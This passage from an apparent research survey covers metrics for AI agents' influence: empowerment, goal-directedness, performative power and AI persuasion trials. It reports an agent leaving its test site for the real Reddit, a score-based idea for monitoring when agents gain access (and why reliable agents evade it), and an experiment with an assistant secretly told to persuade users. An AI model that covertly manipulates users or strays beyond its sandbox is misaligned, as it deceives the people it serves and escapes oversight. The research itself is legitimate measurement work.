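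Differences between actions can also have no effect on the outcome. If the baseline chooses at random between two equivalent commands at each of 20 steps, and the system always uses the first, their histories differ by 20 bits even though they leave identical files. Language models can word the same action in many ways, and many write out their reasoning before they act. Counting the reasoning as part of the history adds differences that never reach the environment. Leaving it out is difficult because the probability of an action is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it.

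## What have measurements on language-model agents found?

Song and colleagues measured how much language-model agents influence what happens next in text games, on websites and in customer-service tasks. Their measure is a form of empowerment, which has a built-in baseline.

### Empowerment and its hidden baseline

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted one measure of how well placed an animal or robot is, whatever it happens to be doing. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, status in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account all bring more options. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could have with its own later sensor readings:

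$$\mathfrak E(s)=\max_{p(a)}I(A;S'\mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $A$ is a sequence of actions chosen in advance, and $S'$ is what the sensors read afterwards.

In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-two logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their introduction, *Empowerment*. On an open grid, a robot that can step in four directions or stay put can reach five squares in one step and 13 in two, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits over one step and 3.70 over two. At the dead end of a corridor, it can reach only two squares in one step, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

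Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows. Suppose a button toggles a light. An agent that can't tell whether the light is on, and thinks both states equally likely, has zero empowerment over it, because pressing the button leaves the chance that it is on at 50%. If the agent can see the light, its empowerment is 1 bit.

Empowerment is a maximum over the ways an agent could choose its actions, so it doesn't depend on how skilfully the agent actually acts. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the maximizing choice only to score a state, not to predict how anyone will act.

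An evaluator needs to score what an agent actually does. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore dropped the maximum and used the policy that the agent follows. They call the result effective empowerment, and they designed it for training robots that help people by giving them more influence over what happens. In the version that Song and colleagues use, it is

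$$\mathcal E(\pi)=\mathbb E_s\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\Big[D\big(P(s_*\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,P_\pi(s_*\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely.

The baseline is the second distribution, $P_\pi(s_*\mid s)$. It averages over the agent's own actions in state $s$, so it is what an observer who knows the agent's policy would expect before seeing its next action. The formula does not use an outside policy, such as waiting or acting at random.

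An agent whose actions are fully predictable can therefore steer strongly and still have zero effective empowerment. When the server has fault A, the server agent always applies fix A, so an observer who knows the fault and the agent's habits learns nothing from seeing the move. A policy that picks one of the four moves at random gets the server running only a quarter of the time, but it scores 0.81 bits because its move determines whether the server runs.

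Effective empowerment and steering are two parts of one total. If $P_a$ is the outcome distribution after action $a$, and $P_0$ is that of any outside baseline in the same state, then

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[D(P_a\,\|\,P_0)\big]=I(A;Y)+D(P_\pi\,\|\,P_0).$$

The left side is how far, on average, the results of the agent's individual actions are from the baseline. $I(A;Y)$ is the part that comes from varying its actions, and $D(P_\pi\|P_0)$ is the steering that remains after averaging over them. With the random policy as the baseline, the server agent has $I(A;Y) = 0$ bits and $D(P_\pi\|P_0) = 2$ bits. The random policy itself has $I(A;Y) = 0.81$ bits and $D(P_\pi\|P_0) = 0$ bits.

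An agent that reliably pursues its goal can still score well if the goal changes from run to run. For example, an agent that always turns towards its goal at a fork scores 1 bit if the goal is equally often on the left and on the right, but zero if the goal is always on the left. This assumes that the score takes account of the fork but not the goal. The score therefore depends on the mix of goals the evaluator assigns, even though the formula contains no goals.

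Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from Myers and colleagues that links effective empowerment to success. If rewards are spread evenly over all states, every state is reachable, and the agent favours better actions according to a particular mathematical rule, then high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward across all those goals. The guarantee doesn't apply to any individual goal, and few real tasks have evenly spread rewards.

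### How EELMA works

Song and colleagues call their estimator EELMA. It has four steps:

1. Collect many triples from recorded runs, each with what the agent saw, what it did and what it saw some steps later.
2. Turn each text into 32 numbers, using a pretrained text encoder with a small trainable addition.
3. Train networks to pick the true later observation out of a line-up, once from the current observation alone and once from the observation and the action together.
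4. Subtract the first score from the second, and average the difference over all triples.

With ideal training, the two scores in step 3 approximate $\log\frac{P(o_*\mid o)}{P(o_*)}$ and $\log\frac{P(o_*\mid o,a)}{P(o_*)}$, where $o$ is an observation. Subtracting them cancels $P(o_*)$ and leaves the log-ratio in the definition. InfoNCE has a ceiling of 8 bits for line-ups of 256, but this had little effect here because the reported averages were all below 1 bit.

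Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two games that are small enough for direct calculation. In Gridworld, GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid with boxes in it. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved four disks between three rods, which allows 81 arrangements. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the directly calculated values was between 0.80 and 0.94. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.)

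The pattern across states also made sense. Scores were lowest when fixed boxes confined the agent to two squares, higher when it had an open route, and highest when it could push the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, scores were lower when all the disks were on one rod. That arrangement allows only two moves, because only the smallest disk can move, while every other arrangement allows three.

The reference values are themselves plug-in estimates from recorded runs, so they are least reliable for states that the agents rarely visited.

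To test whether wording matters, Song and colleagues had a small language model describe each state in varied prose. Some descriptions were strange, such as one that called disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first". The counting method failed, as expected. In Gridworld, EELMA's average barely changed, from 0.149 bits to 0.155, and the directly calculated value was 0.134. In the Tower of Hanoi, its average fell from 0.223 bits to 0.025, and the directly calculated value was 0.295. Song and colleagues also report a typical error of only 0.127 bits for the reworded Tower of Hanoi. That is inconsistent with the average being 0.27 bits too low, unless the two figures weight the states differently.

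### What raised and lowered the scores

Removing the instruction to reason in writing before each move cut effective empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. Rewards also fell, which helps explain the drop in empowerment. That drop would be hard to interpret alone, because effective empowerment is close to zero both for a model that keeps walking into walls and for one that always makes the same good move in a given position.

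Giving agents a memory of their last three steps raised the Tower of Hanoi score from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 scored higher than smaller ones, but Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 showed no such trend. Adding boxes or disks lowered the scores relative to the highest possible value, and rewards fell too.

Song and colleagues then ran four models on WebArena, in copies of GitLab, Reddit, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. For the reward, they used a discounted score that gives less credit for a success that takes more steps. The results for three of the models on Reddit were:

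| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |

GPT-4o had the highest score on all four sites. On Reddit, o3 completed more than three times as many tasks as GPT-4o-mini but scored about the same. The published error bars come from retraining the estimator three times on the same runs, so they don't show how much the scores would vary across new agent runs.

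Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and discounted reward within GitLab, Reddit and the administration pages, but no relationship in the shop. They suggest that the difficulty in the shop was reasoning about prices, since the agents could already navigate the site. Across all 16 pairs of model and site, the correlation was 0.39.

On τ-bench, the correlation was 0.71 over six results, from three sizes of Qwen2.5 on airline and retail tasks. If the rankings were unrelated and the results independent, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would occur about 14% of the time. The same is true of a correlation of 0.39 over 16 results. Simpler measures mostly did worse. For example, the entropy of the states visited had a correlation with reward of 0.16 on WebArena and −0.71 on τ-bench.

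In the airline tasks, the three models, in order of size, scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits. Their rewards followed the same order. However, all three passed fewer tasks (28% to 34%) than the silent agent, which had no influence and passed 38%.

### Where the measurements went wrong

In the retail tasks, the order reversed and weaker models scored higher. All three models passed only 3% to 7% of the tasks. The smaller models invented many different invalid tool calls, and each produced its own error message, so the action predicted the next observation very well even though it had achieved nothing. Using the shop's database as the outcome variable would probably have prevented this, because a rejected call changes what the agent reads but not the database.

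Qwen2.5-32B did poorly on the Reddit tasks but had a fairly high score. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test site for outside pages, most often the real Reddit. These pages were irrelevant to the task, but they made its later observations more varied and more dependent on its actions. Song and colleagues consider the score inflated, which is fair if the aim is to predict success. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent affects would want to detect that it left the test site, but the score alone doesn't distinguish this from skilful browsing.

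The estimates can also be negative, even though the true quantity cannot be. Song and colleagues looked closely at one situation where the agent had to log in to the shop's administration pages with a username and password from another page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never did, and neither did GPT-4o without memory, in 20 runs.

| What the agent typed | Number of times | Average score (bits) |
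|---|---|---|
| Valid username | 458 | 0.448 |
| Invalid username | 22 | 0.170 |
| Valid password | 244 | 0.210 |
| Invalid password | 265 | −0.152 |

Each action's score compares what followed it with what usually followed from the same point. Valid entries scored higher than invalid ones, and for passwords the difference was far too large to be chance. Song and colleagues suggest using jumps in the score to detect when an agent gains access to something, without listing those moments in advance.

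The negative score shows that these estimates can be imprecise. The estimate for invalid passwords is at least 0.15 bits too low, an error about as large as many of the differences between models on WebArena. Typing a valid username also scored higher than typing a valid password, although a username alone doesn't give access to anything.

A more basic problem for monitoring would remain even with perfect estimates. The baseline $P_\pi(s_*\mid s)$ already includes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, so

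$$D\big(P(s_*\mid s,a)\,\|\,P_\pi(s_*\mid s)\big)\le-\log_2\pi(a\mid s).$$

The more reliably an agent logs in, the lower that action can score on this measure. If the agent types the password in 75% of the runs that reach a given page, the action can score at most 0.42 bits. At 99% the limit is 0.014 bits, and at 100% the action scores zero. If the agent were instead compared with an outside policy that rarely logs in, logging in more reliably would raise the score.

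The models in these tests are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026. On WebArena, none of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3 completed more than about 17% of the tasks on any site, so the results mostly describe agents failing at their tasks. Stronger agents may act more consistently in a given situation, which could lower their effective empowerment even as they steer their environment more.

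### Does a goal predict what the agent does?

Measures of goal-directedness start from the agent's choices. MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better a goal predicts those choices than a uniform policy does. For a single decision among $m$ actions, their score is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb E_\pi\left[\log_2\frac{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}{1/m}\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\propto2^{\beta u(s,a)},$$

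where $u(s,a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ in state $s$. The model policy $\pi_\beta$ favours better actions, and $\beta$ sets how strongly, so a clumsy agent can still count as pursuing the goal.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting $\pi_\beta$ gives that direction a probability of 80%, and the score is 0.28 bits. If it always goes towards the cheese, the score is 1 bit. Both scores equal $D_{\min}$, the least divergence from the baseline needed to reach a given success rate, for a baseline that succeeds half the time. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because $\beta$ can be negative.

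A mouse that always goes the right way scores 1 bit even if doing so raises its chance of getting cheese from 50% to only 50.0001%, in which case it hardly steers whether it eats.

The choice of variables also matters for language models. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking the actions it takes, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little.

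Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb E[R_\pi]-\mathbb E[R_0]}{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_c}\mathbb E[R_{\pi'}]-\mathbb E[R_0]}.$$

$R$ is the total reward, and $R_0$ is the reward of a policy that acts uniformly at random. $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies with the same abilities as the agent. The numerator is the agent's gain over the random policy, and the denominator is the gain it could have made by using its abilities fully.

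One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall, and each measurement has an error of about 10%, so a careful builder measures each block several times. With three blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 16.25 cm. Suppose a model estimates heights well enough, when that is its only task, that it could build towers averaging 16 cm. If its towers average 15.5 cm, it scores 0.5, because 15.5 is halfway between the random average and 16.

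Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness (a score of 1), especially when they had to gather information, and often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat.

The measure's weak point is its denominator, which depends on an estimate of the model's abilities. Everitt and colleagues infer those abilities from the model's performance on separate subtasks. If the model makes little effort on the subtasks too, they will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness.

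These measures give different results for the same behaviour, as in the example of the server on a night with fault A. In the table, we assume that every policy could find the fault if it tried, and that the goal and the outcome variable are both whether the server runs.

| Measure | Always applies fix A | Picks a move at random | Always waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
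| Effective empowerment (bits) | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| MacDermott and colleagues' score (bits) | 2 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Everitt and colleagues' score | 1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| KL divergence from the random policy (bits) | 2 | 0 | 0.42 |

### Looking inside the model

An agent can also fail because it has misread its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model had to move to a goal square on grids from 7×7 to 15×15, with the whole grid in view. The share of its moves on a shortest path fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest.

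Rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference, but including a key with no door to open did. The model still picked up the key in 17% of these runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict what was on each square from the model's internal activations. The probe was right about 75% of the time, and even on large grids it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the true map, an average of 57.9% were right on the map decoded by the probe. They conclude that many failures come from the model's imprecise representation of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

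This is suggestive, but the 57.9% should be compared with the share expected from a random map. On an open grid, usually two of the four moves bring the agent closer to its goal, so about half of its mistakes would count as right even on a random map. In a maze only one move is right, and the measured share was likewise lowest in mazes (37.4%) and highest on fairly open grids (88.4%). The true map also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, 87% to 82.5%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single position for the agent and the goal. Considering several likely positions did explain more moves, but it also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

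Arghal and colleagues changed the model's choices only when they altered the activations in all layers at once. They have therefore not yet established that the model acts on the map that the probe decodes.

None of these studies measures how far a language model's outcomes diverge from those of an outside policy. Song and colleagues compare the agent with its own average, and MacDermott and colleagues compare choices instead of outcomes. Everitt and colleagues use a random policy, but compare only average reward, and Arghal and colleagues use the best possible policy. Bostock used a KL score to compare outcomes with those of a blind baseline, but for transformers with at most 402,000 parameters.

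### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score only describes how well someone's chosen formal model fits a system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are edge cases of the mouse and the cheese. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to pursue it as any. If a stone replaces the mouse, it can't do better or worse than it does. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. MacDermott and colleagues answer these cases with a proof that their score is zero for any goal the agent can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, and that whether the mouse "affects" its goal depends on how the modeller sets up the problem.

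They also suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method might handle the stone and the black hole, because it accounts for limited abilities. The formula doesn't quite handle them, because the best possible policy does no better than a random one in either case, which makes the score zero divided by zero.

Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and a tennis player may want only to win or to win by a certain margin. An evaluator can compare goals from a prepared list. MacDermott and colleagues did something similar in a small grid world when they widened the target from one square to four. The score for the official goal fell because more policies now did well, but a search over other goals still gave a high score because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares. No such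 search covers goals that the evaluator's variables can't express. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they describe their score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness.

Probing a model's internals doesn't settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard note that it depends on what the internal states mean, and somebody has to label the examples a probe learns from. This is less of a problem for Arghal and colleagues' probe, because it decodes the contents of squares, which anyone can check against the grid. But they still judged the model's moves against the goal in its prompt.

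Measuring steering avoids part of this dispute, because the evaluator doesn't have to decide what the stone or the mouse wants. Near the black hole, both have zero steering over where they end up, relative to any other way of moving. The evaluator still chooses the baseline and the outcome variable, but two evaluators who make the same choices should get the same number, apart from sampling error.

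Rajcic and Søgaard's last example has two mice that can each see what the other does. If they compete for the cheese, the best choice for one depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. An experimenter can measure steering without solving that game by replacing one mouse with a baseline, letting the other react as it normally would, and recording which one gets the cheese. The result could differ if the other mouse were more timid or more suspicious.

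## How is influence on people measured against a baseline?

Some of the largest experiments that compare an AI system with a baseline have people as the environment. The outcome variables are what people click on, believe and do. Researchers who study online platforms have also proposed a general measure for this setting. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a company's performative power as the largest average change in people's outcomes that it could cause by changing its algorithm:

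$$P=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1{|\mathcal U|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{dist}\big(z(u),z_f(u)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal U$ is a group of people and $\mathcal F$ is the set of changes the company could make. Person $u$'s outcome is $z(u)$ under the current algorithm and $z_f(u)$ under change $f$, and $\mathrm{dist}$ measures how far apart these two outcomes are. $\sup$ means the largest value over all changes in $\mathcal F$.

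Suppose a video site could change its ranking in two ways. One would add 5 minutes a day to everyone's viewing. The other would add 20 minutes for half the users and remove 20 for the rest. The site's performative power over viewing time is then 20 minutes, even though the second change leaves average viewing time the same. Comparing group averages in an experiment would reveal only the 5-minute effect of the first change, which is still a lower bound on performative power. Testing any single change also gives a lower bound.

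Like empowerment, performative power measures a capacity to steer. The video site has the same 20 minutes of power whether or not it changes its ranking. To measure past steering, an evaluator can restrict $\mathcal F$ to one alternative, such as the algorithm the company used before an update. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes both uses.

Hardt and colleagues introduced the measure for competition policy. A platform can earn more by predicting its users better or by making them easier to predict. They prove that a company with little performative power gains little from the second strategy. In their simple market model, a monopoly can have a lot of this power, while two companies with interchangeable services can have none.

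### Rearranging search results

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured a lower bound on this power for Google Search. They built a browser extension that rearranged result pages in about 40 milliseconds, before users saw them. For each new search, the extension randomly chose the normal page or one of six altered versions. Three versions swapped two of the top three results, two hid advertisements or shopping boxes, and one did both.

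Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. The top result normally received 43% of clicks. Moving it down one place reduced its share to 24%, a KL divergence of 0.11 bits if the outcome is whether the user clicks that result. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points.

The extension could hide content but not add any, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimated the effect of adding advertisements and shopping boxes by comparing normal pages with pages where they were hidden. On searches that normally show a shopping box, adding these elements and moving the top result down one place together reduced that result's clicks by 66%.

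This is early evidence from a small sample of 85 people whom the researchers contacted personally. In its Google Shopping decision, the European Commission reports a similar effect in the UK for a two-place drop, which suggests that the result isn't peculiar to this sample. The estimate for Bing is much less reliable, because only about 1% of the clicks came from there.

Power over clicks differs from power over a business. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, with 70% of those visitors arriving when the site ranks in the top two results. If rearranging the results removes an average of 53% of the clicks the site gets in those top positions, Google can redirect about 30% of the site's traffic ($0.8\times0.7\times0.53$).

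### What would people have preferred otherwise?

The search experiment uses Google's existing ranking as its baseline, so it doesn't measure how much that ranking already steers people. Measuring that would require a neutral results page, but some result always has to come first.

The same problem arises for recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos that people see and may change their tastes over time. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random. They call the changes under the random recommender "natural preference shifts". Their measure is

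$$D=\sum_t\mathbb E\big[x_t\cdot u_t-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{base}}\big].$$

$x_t$ describes the item the user chooses at step $t$, and $u_t$ describes the user's preferences at that time. The product $x_t\cdot u_t$ is the item's value to the user under those preferences. The baseline preferences are $u_t^{\text{base}}$. The score is high when users value the items they choose much more than they would have with their baseline preferences.

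Carroll and colleagues tested the measure on simulated users. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

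The unpenalized long-term recommender has a shift score of 8.58 against the random baseline, compared with 3.70 for the short-term recommender and 0.71 for the penalized one. It still looks best if only current preferences count.

Neither baseline is neutral. A system that holds people to their initial preferences would treat a new interest in chess as damage. A random recommender also steers people, and in the simulation it moved users' preferences in the opposite direction from the two unpenalized recommenders. Any random policy also depends on the list it draws from, so a library that is 70% politics produces a mostly political feed. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could consider all the available content before choosing, but no such people exist.

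The results also come from an environment that the researchers designed to reward manipulation. Real preferences are hidden, so applying the method to real users requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. In simulations, the researchers could recover preferences from choices even when this assumption was somewhat wrong.

### Persuasion trials and their controls

Persuasion trials avoid some of these difficulties by asking people for their views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. The baseline was people who had no persuasive conversation. Relative to them, participants who talked to one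 version of GPT-4o moved 11.8 points further towards the side it was assigned, and those who talked to an older version moved 8.6 points further. The estimated effect of the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions was 15.9 points.

A shift of 11.8 points out of 100 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.118 between the two groups' ratings. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least 0.04 bits.

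The measured effect of a conversation with an AI depends on what the control group does. If the control group has no conversation, the effect includes everything that comes with the chat, such as spending time with a chatbot and thinking about the issue. Giving the control group a neutral conversation about something like recycling removes the effect of merely chatting, but not the effect of thinking about the issue.

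Isolating the effect of a chatbot taking a side requires a control group that discusses the same issue with a balanced chatbot. In a preliminary test reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that was either favourable or balanced. The favourable assistant moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and 0.10 of that difference remained three weeks later.

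Using a written message as the baseline measures what conversation adds. In the 2025 experiments, talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points. These differences imply that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points. Some of the extra effect may come from added information rather than the back-and-forth, since a conversation can contain more information than a 200-word message.

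A baseline message written by a person compares the AI with existing persuasion, and the result depends on who wrote the message. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, report that AI conversations before elections in the US, Canada and Poland changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do. But advertisements are shorter than these conversations and can't answer questions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having an AI as the author.

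Human persuaders who use the same chat window are a closer match for an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people in experiments with 6,923 participants. The table shows all effects on opinions in points on a 0–100 scale, relative to a neutral chat with an AI.

| Baseline | Baseline's effect over neutral chat | AI's further gain |
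|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 0 | About 12.9 |
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much it can write in the time available.

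Most of the effect on opinions fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Five to ten months after the 2026 conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### From a paid conversation to ordinary use

These trials measure a chatbot's influence once someone is talking to it about the chosen issue. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues also measured its influence in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 US voters an AI assistant for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version secretly instructed to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income (UBI) whenever the topic fitted naturally. The others kept the unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly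 persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in the vote on a hypothetical ballot proposal.

One reason for the gap is that the secret persuader raised UBI in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the topic mentioned. Assignment to this version increased the share of people who received at least one argument about UBI by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for people who received an argument because of their assignment. That is only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. The secret arguments were also brief.

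A company could make its assistant push harder than this restrained one did, but users might notice. Even in this experiment, users rated the secretly persuasive version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

### When participants affect one another

All these comparisons assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. If persuaded participants talk to friends in the control group, both groups move and the measured difference shrinks. For example, if the treatment moves the treated group by 10 points and these conversations move the control group by 2, the measured effect is 8 points instead of 10.

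Interference can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose a video site promotes a random half of its videos, and these gain 20% more views, all taken from the other half. The promoted videos then get 50% more views than the others (120 versus 80), but promoting every video equally would not change their views.

Researchers can reduce interference by assigning whole towns or schools to one policy, but this leaves far fewer independent units to compare. In the search experiment, one search might affect the next, because people who keep getting poor results may stop trusting the top result. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore kept their changes small. They report that an earlier experiment on Bing, in the Commission's investigation, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

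Some effects appear only when nearly everyone uses the system. Video makers may change their content to suit a new ranking algorithm, but not if only the 85 users of an extension see its rankings. Political opponents may deploy persuasive chatbots of their own, which could cancel the effect measured in a trial with only one chatbot.

Small effects can also matter at scale but be hard to measure. A shift of one percentage point among 10 million voters is 100,000 votes. The 95% interval for the secret persuader's effect on the hypothetical vote ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points. A study needs about 39,000 people in each group to detect a one-point change from 50% support with 80% power, or fewer if researchers can use participants' earlier answers to reduce noise.

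### What people say and what they do

Most persuasion trials rely on self-reports, and participants may give the answer they think the researchers want. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore also recorded whether people signed real petitions with their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, conversations with a persuasive AI raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with neutral AI conversations.

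The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. These figures are imprecise because there were so few conditions, and the 95% interval for the first runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. A direct comparison of strategies in the second experiment is more convincing. Giving people facts about the issue changed attitudes most but raised signatures least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of strategies.

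Effects on actions can fade too. In the comparison with professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Consent and the limits of experiments

Experiments on people, unlike those on simulated servers, need consent, which can itself change the result. Participants in the election trials knew the AI would try to persuade them, so, as Nature Asia notes, it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real political settings. Velez and colleagues told participants they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more wary than ordinary users. Fuller disclosure would have defeated the purpose of testing secret persuasion. In the petition experiments,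 the researchers told the AI to hide its persuasive intent and debriefed participants afterwards.

Withholding a system can also be unethical. If an assistant helps people notice dangerous symptoms, a control group without it may come to harm. Researchers can instead compare two acceptable versions, or give people the assistant at different, randomly chosen times so that everyone eventually gets it. The second design can measure early effects, but there is no control group once everyone has access.

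These limits matter most for performative power, because it is a maximum over every change a company could make, including changes that would be unethical to try on people. Ethical experiments can therefore give only a lower bound.
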